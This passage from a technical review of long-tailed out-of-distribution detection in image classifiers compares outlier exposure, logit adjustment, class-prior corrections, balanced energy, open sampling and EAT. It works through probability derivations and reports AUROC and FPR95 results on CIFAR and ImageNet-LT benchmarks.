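|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.92 | 89.91 | 72.62 | 73.56 |
| Re-weighting | 89.34 | 90.45 | 72.07 | 74.23 |
| τ-normalisation | 89.58 | 90.95 | 72.71 | 74.57 |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46 | 91.56 | 72.56 | 74.77 |

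The only gain in the OE columns, 0.09 points for τ-normalisation on CIFAR100-LT, is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Re-weighting made both AUROC and FPR95 worse on both datasets. Miao and colleagues also list the OE combinations, but their AUROCs for CIFAR10-LT are identical to the earlier ones, so they are not independent evidence.

Miao and colleagues blame OE's uniform target, which they consider a poor fit for long-tailed data. This target can conflict with logit adjustment. Suppose an OE network trained on CIFAR10-LT works perfectly and gives a novel image a probability of 10% for each class. Adjusting the logits for class frequency with τ = 1 then divides each probability by the class's size and rescales the total to 1. The probability of truck rises to 40%, so the image looks less novel and could be taken for a truck. An outlier class probably reduces this conflict,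 since outliers have their own target and don't need equal probabilities across the known classes.

Logit adjustment may also help when training includes no outliers. Peng and colleagues trained a logit-adjusted classifier on CIFAR10-LT without outliers, and its maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 81.32, compared with 72.28 for Wang and colleagues' unadjusted network. The two teams used different sets of novel images, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

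### Errors in both directions

Wang and colleagues blamed the fall in detection on overlap between tail classes and novel inputs, and regarded head classes as fairly safe. To check which classes the errors involve, Liu and colleagues tested OE, PASCL and an energy-based detector, all trained on CIFAR10-LT, with each threshold set to catch 95% of novel test images. They counted the known images that each detector wrongly rejected, by true class, and the novel images it wrongly accepted, by predicted class.

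For all three detectors, most of the rejected known images came from tail classes, as the first explanation predicts, but the network assigned most of the accepted novel images to head classes. If overlap with tail classes were the whole problem, most of these novel images should have received tail labels.

Liu and colleagues found no such skew among the novel images that the detectors correctly rejected, so a general preference for common classes doesn't fully explain it. For those images, OE's average probability for each of the ten classes lay between 0.11 and 0.16. The skew appears in the small group of novel images that look most like known ones. Its exact size is unclear because they give the error counts only as bar charts.

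Miao and colleagues found the same two tendencies by averaging scores instead of counting errors. They used a network with an outlier class on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT. On average, the network gave known images from tail classes higher outlier scores, and it assigned novel images higher confidence for head classes. These averages don't depend on a threshold, so the pattern isn't limited to the 95% setting.

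The two errors are also connected, because a single threshold applies to every class. Suppose the network is 60% confident that a novel image shows an airplane, and 40% confident that a real truck is a truck. Any threshold that accepts the truck also accepts the novel image. Some of the apparent confusion between tail classes and novel inputs may therefore come from novel inputs that resemble head classes. It would help to make the network more confident about real trucks or less confident that novel images show airplanes. PASCL is designed to do only the first, and leaves head classes out of its contrastive loss. Liu and colleagues derive both errors from a single bias in the estimated probabilities.

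The first explanation still accounts for most of the problem. In Miao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR100-LT, OE's AUROC was 64.08 for tail classes and 84.42 for head classes. But 84.42 is still well short of perfect separation, so OE also confuses some head-class samples with out-of-distribution samples.

### What feature plots can show

The main evidence for the first explanation was a plot by Wang and colleagues in which novel images overlap with images of horses and ships. It shows the features of 100 test images from each known class and 100 novel images, reduced to two dimensions. In a matching plot for balanced training, the novel images were separate from every class. Such plots remain popular. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use one in *VMF-GOS* to argue that their method separates CIFAR-100 classes from LSUN scenes.

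A plot is useful for choosing which classes to examine, but not for measuring how well a detector separates them. A ResNet18 produces 512 features per image, and a two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between points in that space. Two groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full feature space. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the width of a gap between two distant groups means little.

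The features in the plot also contain information that the detector doesn't use. A softmax or energy score depends only on the ten logits, one for each class. Features can therefore change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the score, so two groups could look well separated in a plot and still get the same scores. Peng and colleagues found that tail classes often vary more than head classes in these directions.

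The number and source of the plotted images matter too. At a threshold that catches 95% of novel images, the detector would wrongly accept only about five out of 100. A reader could easily miss five dots among the airplanes, which may be why the errors involving head classes went unnoticed at first. Feng and colleagues plotted 300 novel images and saw a few mixed with head classes. However, all 300 came from SVHN, the easiest of the six test sets for their CIFAR10-LT network. The clear separation in their second plot, after training with their own method, is therefore weak evidence of how well the method separates harder novel inputs.

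## What probability theory says about the bias against rare classes

Detectors trained on long-tailed data tend to reject images from rare (tail) classes and to accept novel images that resemble common (head) classes. Liu and colleagues attribute both errors to the uneven class frequencies in the training data. They derive a factor that is meant to convert the learned probability that an image is in-distribution (ID) into the one a detector would learn from balanced classes. The factor shifts the probability in the right direction, but one step of the derivation fails when some inputs are novel, and correcting that step changes the formula.

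### The bias factor

Let P(i|x) be the probability that input x is ID, and P(y|x) the probability that it belongs to known class y. The two are related by

$$P(y|x) = P(y|x,i)\,P(i|x)$$

where P(y|x,i) is the probability of class y if x is ID, which an ordinary softmax estimates. P(y) is the share of training images in class y. The label "bal" marks the same quantities when all K classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives

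$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(x|y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}, \qquad P^{\text{bal}}(y|x) = \frac{P^{\text{bal}}(x|y)\,\frac{1}{K}}{P^{\text{bal}}(x)}$$

Here P(x|y) is how likely class y is to produce the image x, and P(x) is how likely x is overall. Liu and colleagues assume that P(x) is the same in both cases. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives

$$P^{\text{bal}}(y|x) = \frac{\gamma_y(x)}{P(y)}\,P(y|x), \qquad \gamma_y(x) = \frac{P^{\text{bal}}(x|y)}{K\,P(x|y)}$$

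and adding this up over the known classes gives the result:

$$P^{\text{bal}}(i|x) = \beta(x)\,P(i|x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \frac{\gamma_y(x)}{P(y)}\,P(y|x,i)$$

The factor γ allows for a class looking different in the balanced data. If a class looks the same however common it is, γ is 1/K. β is then the average of 1/(K·P(y)) over the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. This term is large for rare classes and small for common ones. Airplanes make up 40% of CIFAR10-LT and trucks 0.4%, so β is 0.25 for an image classified as an airplane with probability 1 and 24.8 for one classified as a truck with probability 1. Multiplying by β makes trucks look more familiar and novel images that resemble airplanes less familiar, which counteracts both errors.

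Novel images get a small β only if the classifier gives head classes more probability than tail classes. If it gives all ten classes equal probability, as OE trains it to do for outliers, β is 6.2. Detection then depends on P(i|x) already being very low.

### Correcting the odds instead

Suppose a detector is 99% sure that a clear photograph of an airplane is ID. Multiplying that probability by 0.25 lowers it to about 25%, although making trucks more common is no reason to think that the airplane is novel. For an equally clear photograph of a truck, the product is about 25, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

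The problem comes from assuming that P(x) stays the same when the classes are balanced. Balancing makes truck images more likely and airplane images less likely, so P(x) must change. The assumption does no harm in ordinary classification, because the class probabilities have to add up to 1 and rescaling them removes any factor they share. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) keeps the factor P(x)/P^bal(x) in its derivation and points out that normalisation absorbs it. In novelty detection, the probabilities of the known classes add up to P(i|x), which the detector needs, and rescaling them to 1 would discard that quantity.

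The following derivation is this report's own. It avoids the problem by working with odds, the probability of being ID divided by the probability of being OOD. Assume that only the frequencies of the known classes change. The overall share q of ID inputs stays the same, and so does the appearance of each class and of the novel inputs. With o standing for OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(i|x)}{P(o|x)} = \frac{q\sum_y P(y)\,P(x|y)}{(1-q)\,P(x|o)}$$

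P(x) has cancelled out. Balancing the classes replaces P(y) with 1/K in the numerator and leaves the denominator alone, so it multiplies the odds by

$$B(x) = \frac{\sum_y \frac{1}{K}P(x|y)}{\sum_y P(y)\,P(x|y)} = \sum_y \frac{P(y|x,i)}{K\,P(y)}$$

The last step holds because, among ID inputs, P(x|y) is proportional to P(y|x,i)/P(y). B(x) equals β(x) with γ = 1/K, but it multiplies the odds instead of the probability. The airplane's odds of being ID fall from 99:1 to about 25:1, which is still a 96% probability.

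In an example with two known classes, the head class has 90% of the training images and the tail class has 10%. One input is a tail image, and the classifier gives it a tail probability of 0.8. Its B is (0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1)/2, or 4.11. The other input is novel, and the classifier gives it a head probability of 0.95.

| | Tail input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| B(x) | 4.11 | 0.78 |
| Learned probability of being ID | 0.20 | 0.60 |
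| After multiplying the probability | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| After multiplying the odds | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Both corrections help the tail input and hurt the novel one. Multiplying the probability puts the tail input ahead. Correcting the odds only reduces the novel input's lead from 0.40 to 0.03, so unequal class frequencies explain most, but not all, of this detector's mistake.

The reversal depends on how many outliers the training set contains, so it isn't a real advantage of multiplying probabilities. With ten times as many outliers, an ideal detector's odds would be ten times lower for both inputs, and its probabilities would be 0.024 and 0.130. Multiplying these by B gives 0.100 and 0.101, which puts the novel input ahead again. The odds correction gives the same order however many outliers there are.

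The underlying idea predates this literature. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) deals with classifiers whose training data don't reflect the real class frequencies. Case-control studies, for example, typically recruit far more patients than a random sample would contain. Treating "novel" as one more class, whose frequency stays fixed, leads to the odds correction above.

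COCL, the outlier-class method of Miao and colleagues, already uses an equivalent correction at test time. It divides the exponential of each known class's logit by that class's share of the training images, leaves the outlier class unchanged, and rescales everything to add up to 1. This multiplies the odds of being ID by K·B(x). Since K is the same for every input, the ranking and the AUROC are the same as with B(x). Miao and colleagues tested this step by itself on a network with a plain outlier class:

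| Training set | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 89.91 | 92.06 | 74.48 | 79.40 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 73.56 | 75.51 | 41.54 | 45.62 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.67 | 70.37 | 44.77 | 50.16 |

AUROC rises by about two points on every dataset, with no change to training. When Liu and colleagues instead multiplied a trained detector's probabilities by β with a constant γ, its AUROC on CIFAR10-LT rose only from 90.06 to 90.34. The networks differ, so this isn't a direct test of the two formulas, but the result suggests that using the odds works better.

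### Training with a learned γ

Liu and colleagues mainly use β during training. Their detector adds one output g(x) to the classifier and learns to tell known images from auxiliary outliers. The sigmoid function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns this output into a probability of being ID. They want g to represent the balanced probability, but the training data are unbalanced. The loss therefore converts g back to its unbalanced equivalent, g − Δ, before comparing it with the correct answer:

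$$\Delta(x) = \log\left[\beta(x) + (\beta(x)-1)\,e^{g(x)}\right]$$

For a tail image, β is large and Δ is positive, so the network has to produce a higher g to reach the same loss. For an outlier that resembles a head class, Δ is negative, so g has to be lower. At test time the detector uses only g, so the method adds no computation.

The loss follows the theorem except that Liu and colleagues set Δ to zero whenever it would be negative for a known image or positive for an outlier, to avoid conflict with the ordinary loss. Known airplanes therefore never get the easier target that follows from the theorem. In the odds version, which Liu and colleagues did not test, Δ would be log B(x), the detection counterpart of logit adjustment during training.

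An extra layer of the network predicts γ. The table compares versions of the method on CIFAR10-LT:

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06 | 33.39 |
| Trained with constant γ | 89.75 | 32.67 |
| Trained with γ learned per class | 92.04 | 31.24 |
| Trained with γ learned per class and image | 92.23 | 29.95 |
| Test time only, constant γ | 90.34 | 32.10 |
| Test time only, γ per class taken from another model | 90.86 | 30.80 |

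The FPR95 figures probably treat OOD samples as the positive class, since OE has an FPR95 of 34.06 in the same experiments, close to the 34.65 that Wang and colleagues report under that definition.

The theorem in its simplest form uses a constant γ, and training with that did not improve AUROC. Almost all of the method's gain comes from letting the learned γ differ between classes. Letting it also depend on the image adds 0.19 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.26 that Liu and colleagues report for the version combined with PASCL.

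γ may partly correct for the missing factor P(x)/P^bal(x). By the odds derivation, this factor equals 1/(1 − P(i|x) + P(i|x)·B(x)). It is 0.62 for the tail input in the two-class example and 1.15 for the novel input that resembles the head class. A γ that corrects for the error should therefore be lower for tail classes, and Liu and colleagues found that it was. They explain the pattern differently, arguing that a network trained on few examples of a tail class learns the class too narrowly and overestimates P(x|y) for the training images.

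Another, simpler explanation is that the training loss lowers γ mainly for tail classes. The only term that trains γ directly is a penalty that applies when β(x)·σ(g(x)), which should be a probability, exceeds 1. This happens mainly for tail images, where dividing by P(y) has the largest effect. The penalty does not compare γ with the ratio of likelihoods in the theorem. The observed pattern fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for the theorem.

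The learned γ may also compensate for a double correction. Liu and colleagues train their classifier with logit adjustment, so its softmax already approximates the probabilities for equally common classes. Their formula then divides by the class frequencies again. In the two-class example, an ideal logit-adjusted classifier gives the novel input a head probability of 0.68 instead of 0.95. With constant γ, the formula then gives a β of 1.98 instead of 0.78, which makes the novel input look more familiar. This could explain why constant γ had so little effect.

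The loss also raised the AUROC of three other detectors on CIFAR10-LT, from 89.91 to 91.52 for OE, from 90.27 to 91.41 for an energy score, and from 88.26 to 89.30 for a score based on distances to the known classes in feature space.

### Class frequencies as the reference for novel inputs

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, use class frequencies without retraining the network or using outliers. They argue that the network's output should be compared with the class prior, meaning the training frequencies P(y), rather than with a uniform distribution, as in many scores. If a novel image carries no information about the known classes, the best prediction of its class is the prior.

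They apply this in two ways. Where a score uses the uniform distribution, they replace it with the class prior. The maximum softmax probability, for example, becomes the largest value of $p_y(x) - P(y)$. Take again the novel image that a CIFAR10-LT classifier is 60% sure shows an airplane, and the real truck that it is only 40% sure is a truck. Subtracting the class shares leaves 20% for the novel image and almost 40% for the truck, which puts them in the right order. Other scores they multiply by a weight,

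$$W(x) = 1 - \cos(p(x), P(y))$$

where the cosine measures how similar the classifier's probabilities are to the class frequencies. On CIFAR10-LT, the weight would be 0.20 for a certain airplane and 0.99 for a certain truck. It works in the same direction as β but can't grow without limit.

Jiang and colleagues tested both strategies on a strongly imbalanced version of ImageNet, with novel images of wildlife, scenes and textures. ODIN is a softened version of the maximum softmax probability, and GradNorm measures the distance from the uniform distribution through the gradients it produces in the network. The table gives the average AUROC over four sets of novel images for two networks, ResNet101 and the smaller MobileNet:

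| Score | ResNet101, original | ResNet101, corrected | MobileNet, original | MobileNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 60.03 | 60.71 | 63.69 | 63.93 |
| ODIN | 60.69 | 77.73 | 69.49 | 76.63 |
| Energy | 59.93 | 73.02 | 69.84 | 74.89 |
| GradNorm | 71.26 | 76.05 | 67.41 | 70.75 |

The softmax score hardly improves, probably because each of the 1,000 classes has such a small share of the images that subtracting it changes little. The large gains for ODIN and energy come from the cosine weight, whose benefit may depend on which classes are rare. The cosine alone, used as a score, reached an average AUROC of 77.65 on this training set. It averaged about 65 on ten other training sets with randomly chosen rare classes, where uncorrected GradNorm averaged 72. Corrected GradNorm still beat the uncorrected version by 2.7 points on those ten sets.

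The correction also shifts errors from tail classes to head classes. For GradNorm on ResNet101, the AUROC for tail classes rose by 7 to 11 points on all four sets of novel images. For head classes, it fell from 73.13 to 68.13 on one of the two sets of scenes and from 68.86 to 61.71 on the other.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. A classifier learns class probabilities for ID images, but its training doesn't make it output the class frequencies for novel ones. Many novel images also carry information about the known classes, since a bus looks more like a truck than like a frog. When Jiang and colleagues trained on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the novel images, subtracting the class frequencies lowered the AUROC of the softmax score from 81.76 to 74.75, but reweighting the energy score raised its AUROC from 83.61 to 85.40.

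Liu and colleagues compared their method with reweighted ODIN on the same imbalanced ImageNet data, using MobileNet. Their method had an average AUROC of 79.5, against 76.6 for reweighted ODIN. But they retrained the network with artificial outliers, while Jiang and colleagues only rescored an existing one. There is no result for training on the artificial outliers alone, so we can't conclude from these scores that β is the better correction.

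On CIFAR10-LT, Liu and colleagues list an AUROC of 92.08 for a method called ClassPrior, the same figure that Miao and colleagues give. This method is probably not the test-time one, because Miao and colleagues describe it as training the predictions on outliers to follow a long-tailed distribution, and a softmax score without outlier training reaches only about 72 to 74 on this benchmark.

### What class frequencies can't correct

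Rare classes appear at a different frequency in training than in the test set, and the network has few examples from which to learn what they look like. The formulas above address only the mismatch in frequency. They take the estimate of P(y|x,i) as given, so they fail when that estimate is poor. Suppose the network in the two-class example has seen so few tail examples that it gives the real tail image a tail probability of 0.05 instead of 0.8. B(x) is then 0.78, the same as for the novel input, and the correction makes a known image look more novel.

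Jiang and colleagues compared balanced and imbalanced ImageNet training sets with the same total number of images, a control that the CIFAR experiments lack. All four scores in the table above did worse after imbalanced training, so uneven classes hurt detection even when the total amount of data is fixed. The comparison doesn't separate the two problems, because the rare classes still had fewer images than in the balanced set.

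On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC of Miao and colleagues' plain outlier-class detector was 5.29 points higher at ρ = 10 than at ρ = 100. Their frequency correction at ρ = 100 recovers 2.15 of those points, or about 40%. Much of the rest probably comes from having too few examples of the rare classes, although an imperfect correction and the smaller training set could account for some of it.

A better estimate of the network's bias might recover a little more. Bhat and colleagues averaged a trained network's predicted probabilities over its training set and found a stronger preference for head classes than the class sizes implied. On CIFAR10-LT at ρ = 100, classification accuracy was 82.31% without correction, 83.82% after correcting for class sizes, and 84.14% after correcting for the measured preference. With the same correction, a network trained at ρ = 10 reached 92.82%, so most of the difference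 in accuracy between the two training sets remained.

The shortage of examples matters more where classes are smaller. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the frequency correction raised tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT from 56.52% to 76.57%, close to the overall accuracy of 79.40%. On CIFAR100-LT, whose classes are much smaller, it more than doubled tail accuracy, from 12.06% to 28.44%, but this was still well below the overall accuracy of 45.62%. Liu and colleagues also attribute the remaining imbalance in their detector's errors to the scarcity of tail-class images.

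## Trials of training methods that treat each sample on its own

A training set with few images of trucks can still come with hundreds of thousands of auxiliary outliers. Open sampling, balanced energy, outlier classes and EAT all change how the network learns from those outliers. None of these methods compares samples with each other, so their scores show what a detector can achieve without using relations between samples.

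### What a uniform target asks of the network

When classes are balanced, the uniform target in outlier exposure (OE) is also the best prediction for an image from a known class that carries no information about which class it is. In CIFAR10-LT, the best prediction for such an image matches the class shares in the training data, which include 40% for airplane and 0.4% for truck. Unless the network recognises an image as an outlier, the classification part of the OE loss favours these shares while the outlier part favours equal probabilities.

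A uniform target also mixes two kinds of doubt. In its original cross-entropy form, the OE loss is smallest when the network outputs

$$p_c(x) = r(x)\,P(c|x,i) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

where r(x) is the probability that x is a known image and not an outlier, with outliers weighted by λ. Take a CIFAR10-LT image that is certainly known but could equally be an automobile or a truck. Its highest probability is 0.5. An image that is an outlier with probability 0.56, and otherwise certainly a truck, also gets 0.5. The maximum softmax probability can't separate the two. The same thing happens with balanced data, but doubt about the class is more common when a class has only 50 training images.

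An alternative is to use the class frequencies as the target. This removes the first conflict but makes the softmax score worse, because a perfectly trained network would then be 40% confident that every novel image shows an airplane. The results are mixed. *Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of only 84.15 on its own test sets for OE trained this way on CIFAR10-LT. But in Miao and colleagues' results on the usual six sets, ClassPrior, which also fits outliers to a long-tailed distribution, beats uniform OE by 2.3 points.

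### Random labels for outliers

Open sampling gives each outlier a randomly chosen known class as its label and draws a new label in every epoch. Rare classes come up more often, which is meant to even out the class frequencies. If P(j) is the share of class j in the training data, the probability of drawing it is

$$\Gamma_j = \frac{a - P(j)}{Ka - 1}$$

The constant a sets how uneven the labels are. With the default value for CIFAR10-LT, an outlier gets the label "truck" 13% of the time and "airplane" 0.1% of the time. With a = 5, the figures are almost equal, at 10.2% and 9.4%. The loss also weights each outlier in proportion to the Γ of its label.

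Open sampling is closely related to OE. Without the weights, its cross-entropy on an outlier, averaged over the random label draws, equals that of OE with Γ as the target. The weights make the target proportional to Γ² instead. If every label is equally likely, the average loss equals that of the original OE.

Wei, Tao and colleagues prove that uniform random labels leave the predictions of an ideal classifier unchanged, because such labels add the same amount to every class. But they also assume that outliers never coincide with known images, in which case no choice of outlier labels would change how an ideal classifier treats known images. The theory therefore can't explain why some labels work better than others. Real networks do apply what they learn from outliers to known images, and accuracy fell when every outlier had the label of the rarest class.

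The table gives their detection results on CIFAR10-LT, averaged over three kinds of noise and seven image collections:

| Training | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 75.20 | 32.71 | 56.10 | 71.83 |
| OE, class frequencies as target | 84.15 | 36.86 | 32.38 | 66.74 |
| Open sampling, default | 92.40 | 58.38 | 20.68 | 77.62 |
| Open sampling, nearly uniform | 94.26 | 75.91 | 22.13 | 75.16 |

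Favouring rare classes improved accuracy, but nearly uniform labels gave a better AUROC and a much better AUPR. This counts against the idea that the uniform target is OE's main weakness, although the table has no row for ordinary uniform OE. On the usual six test sets, Choi and colleagues list an AUROC of 90.24 for open sampling, and Miao and colleagues list 91.94. Both list about 89.8 for OE.

### Pushing harder on outliers that look like common classes

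Balanced energy builds on EnergyOE, which replaces the softmax score with the energy $E(x) = -\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Energy is low when at least one logit $z_j$ is large, so known images should have low energy and outliers high energy. EnergyOE penalises known images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$.

Choi and colleagues noticed that a trained classifier spreads outliers unevenly over the known classes. They run the classifier on the outliers and count the share it assigns to each class. They then raise each share to a power, 0.75 for the long-tailed sets, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With $w_j$ for the rescaled share, each outlier gets the value

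$$Z(x) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)$$

which is large if the outlier resembles a class that attracts many outliers. The loss, which they add to the usual cross-entropy, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[Z(x)\,\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}+\alpha Z(x)-E(x))^2\right]$$

The published equation reverses the subtraction in the outlier term, which contradicts the paper's description, so the version here follows the description. Z serves as both a weight and an extra margin. On CIFAR10-LT, where $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5 and α is 10, an outlier with a Z of 0.3 has to reach an energy of −2, while one with a Z of 0.02 only has to reach −4.8 and gets one-fifteenth of the weight. The loss therefore pushes hardest on outliers that resemble the classes to which the network most often assigns outliers.

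Balanced energy raised AUROC from 91.92 to 92.56 on CIFAR10-LT and from 76.40 to 77.75 on CIFAR100-LT, compared with EnergyOE fine-tuned in the same way. Either the weight or the margin, used alone, gave more than half of each gain. Balanced energy beat plain EnergyOE on CIFAR10-LT at every power tested from 0.1 to 1.25, so the improvement doesn't depend on careful tuning of the power.

Two controls support the explanation. Reversing the shares, so that outliers resembling less common classes got the most pressure, lowered AUROC on CIFAR10-LT to 90.75 and accuracy from 74.53% to 64.24%. On the balanced versions of the two datasets, balanced energy gained only 0.06 and 0.01 points. However, balanced energy did worse than EnergyOE on one of the hardest tests, with an AUROC of 59.40 compared with 61.15 when CIFAR-10 supplied the novel images for CIFAR100-LT.

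Balanced energy also beats PASCL, which compares samples with each other, by 1.57 points on CIFAR10-LT and 4.43 on CIFAR100-LT. More than half of each lead comes from fine-tuning with an energy loss, since plain EnergyOE already beats PASCL by 0.93 and 3.08 points. On ImageNet-LT, Miao and colleagues report 71.16 for balanced energy and 68.00 for PASCL.

### One outlier class

Adding an outlier class gives the classifier K + 1 outputs. Every auxiliary outlier has the label K + 1, and the OOD score is the softmax probability of that class. Unlike OE, this separates uncertainty about which of the K classes an image belongs to from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. For example, an image that could be an automobile or a truck can split its probability between those two classes and still have almost none in the outlier class.

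Remedies for imbalance help an outlier class but not OE, so the gap between the two depends on whether training includes one. With logit adjustment, Miao and colleagues found that moving from OE to an outlier class raises AUROC from 89.46 to 91.56 on CIFAR10-LT and from 73.44 to 74.77 on CIFAR100-LT. Without it, the gains are 0.15 and 0.04, well within the variation between training runs. The differences in FPR95, with ID as positive, are larger:

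| | CIFAR10-LT, OE | CIFAR10-LT, outlier class | CIFAR100-LT, OE | CIFAR100-LT, outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53.19 | 41.13 | 86.30 | 81.93 |
| Logit adjustment | 53.38 | 36.50 | 86.13 | 80.33 |

FPR95 improves even without a remedy, by 12 points on CIFAR10-LT. This is probably because the outlier class helps tail classes, which matter more when in-distribution samples are the positive class. AUROC rose by about 2 points for tail classes on both datasets and fell slightly for head classes.

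The effect also depends on the novel images. On CIFAR100-LT without a remedy, the outlier class gained over 2 points on each of the two scene collections but lost 3.2 on house numbers and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues found a somewhat larger average gain on this dataset, where a plain outlier class scored 73.93 and OE scored 72.85. COCL adds further training losses to the outlier class, and some of these losses compare samples.

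### Several outlier classes and pasted images

Wei and colleagues argue that outliers collected from the web are too varied for a single class. Their method, EAT, uses 3 outlier classes on CIFAR10-LT and 30 on the other two datasets. The outliers aren't labeled by hand. Instead, at each training step, each outlier's label is the outlier class to which the network gives the highest probability, so similar outliers can end up in the same class. The OOD score is the total probability of the outlier classes.

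EAT also creates extra images of rare classes. It cuts a patch from a tail-class image, pastes it onto a random outlier or head-class image, and keeps the tail-class label. A truck, for example, then appears against many backgrounds, so the network has to rely on the truck itself. Because the patch may miss the object, these images count only 5% as much as ordinary ones. Although pasting combines two images, neither the loss nor the score depends on how similar they are.

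Finally, EAT averages three classifiers that share the same features, and fine-tunes them on known images with logit adjustment. The table shows what happens without each part, with SVHN as the only novel set:

| Version | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | Accuracy, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | Accuracy, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAT | 97.92 | 81.31 | 83.11 | 46.23 |
| No self-assigned outlier labels | 84.91 | 77.48 | 74.04 | 46.68 |
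| No fine-tuning | 96.10 | 78.49 | 81.77 | 43.34 |
| No pasting | 96.62 | 79.63 | 79.52 | 43.93 |
| One classifier | 97.08 | 80.38 | 80.70 | 45.82 |

Removing the outlier labels causes by far the largest drop in the table, but those 13 points overstate the advantage over ordinary OE. On SVHN with CIFAR10-LT, OE reaches an AUROC of about 95, 10 points above the version without these labels, so something else must have harmed that version. The table also doesn't compare several outlier classes with one. In a separate test on CIFAR10-LT, changing the number of classes made little difference.

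Pasting adds 1.3 points on CIFAR10-LT and 3.6 on CIFAR100-LT, where rare classes have even fewer images. EAT's advantage over PASCL also depends on how severe the imbalance is. On CIFAR10-LT, EAT's AUROC is 1.88 points higher at ρ = 100 but only 0.12 points higher at ρ = 50, where PASCL has the lower FPR95.

Feng and colleagues reran EAT without its fine-tuning step, because their own method has none. The AUROCs are:

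| Training set | EAT, original | EAT, rerun | Lead over OE, original | Lead over OE, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 92.87 | 90.98 | 3.10 | 2.37 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 75.45 | 72.97 | 2.54 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet-LT | 69.84 | 69.55 | 3.51 | 1.19 |

On CIFAR100-LT the lead almost disappears. Fine-tuning added 1.3 points on this dataset in EAT's own test with SVHN, so leaving it out may account for about half of the fall. In the same reruns, DAC, an older detector with a single outlier class, scored 89.91, 72.51 and 75.61 on the three datasets. EAT is slightly better on the two CIFAR sets and 6 points worse on ImageNet-LT, though it is more accurate on all three. Feng and colleagues confirm that they also left out COCL's test-time correction, as COCL's lower scores suggested.

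Better detection may reduce accuracy on common (head) classes. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, He, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that EAT had lower head accuracy than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Wei and colleagues compared EAT with OE instead, and report that EAT's head accuracy on ImageNet-LT is 5.17 points higher.

### How much depends on the auxiliary outliers

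All these methods rely on training outliers that resemble the novel inputs seen at test time. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked for this resemblance in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, using networks trained on CIFAR100-LT. The six novel test sets produced clearly different patterns of energy across the known classes, and the house numbers in SVHN differed widely from the training outliers.

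A mismatch can make a detector worse than guessing. Miao and colleagues took detectors trained on CIFAR10-LT and tested them on computer-generated blobs, which are shapeless patches with sharp edges. OE's AUROC on the blobs was 43.80, although it scored above 97 on two kinds of random noise. Other detectors trained on photographs did much better on the blobs, with AUROCs of 91.50 for open sampling, 93.18 for balanced energy and 96.87 for an outlier class.

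All of these methods have more trouble detecting novel images that closely resemble the known classes. When the training data was CIFAR100-LT and the novel images came from CIFAR-10, OE scored 62.60, training with an outlier class scored 60.29, and balanced energy scored 59.40.

Choosing which outliers to train on can help a little. Feng and colleagues divide candidate outliers into tail-like, head-like and neutral groups, based on how much probability the network gives to tail classes. They train on a mixture of all three groups, then on neutral outliers only. Adding this method to a detector that also had contrastive losses raised AUROC on CIFAR100-LT from 74.15 to 75.29.

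Results without any auxiliary outliers are much worse. Choi and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 89.25 | 74.55 | 76.14 | 61.17 |
| Energy score, no outliers | 91.55 | 80.33 | 79.78 | 64.08 |
| Balanced energy, with outliers | 96.83 | 92.56 | 85.85 | 77.75 |

Switching from the softmax score to energy requires no retraining and gains 5.8 points on CIFAR10-LT. Training on outliers with balanced energy adds another 12.2 points there and 13.7 on CIFAR100-LT, about twice the gains of 5.3 and 6.1 on the balanced versions of these datasets.

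A better classifier doesn't make up for the missing outliers. Wei and colleagues tested two classifiers designed for long-tailed data, RIDE and GLMC, on CIFAR-100. GLMC was 6 points more accurate than RIDE (54.51% against 48.49%) but had a slightly lower AUROC (65.01 against 66.18). Adding EAT raised the AUROC to 73.07 for GLMC and 72.41 for RIDE, but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GLMC and 0.6 for RIDE.

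Anudeep and Sundaresan describe the HOD loss, which uses the rare classes as outliers and so needs no outside images. However, it suits only tasks in which rare classes count as novel.

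## Trials of training methods that compare pairs of samples

Contrastive losses train a network by comparing its training images with one another. Wang and colleagues applied them to long-tailed out-of-distribution detection in 2022 with PASCL, and COCL, TSCL, PATT and RSCL are later variants. Most of these methods beat their baselines, but the comparisons between samples usually account for only part of the gain, and sometimes for almost none of it.

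### The supervised contrastive loss

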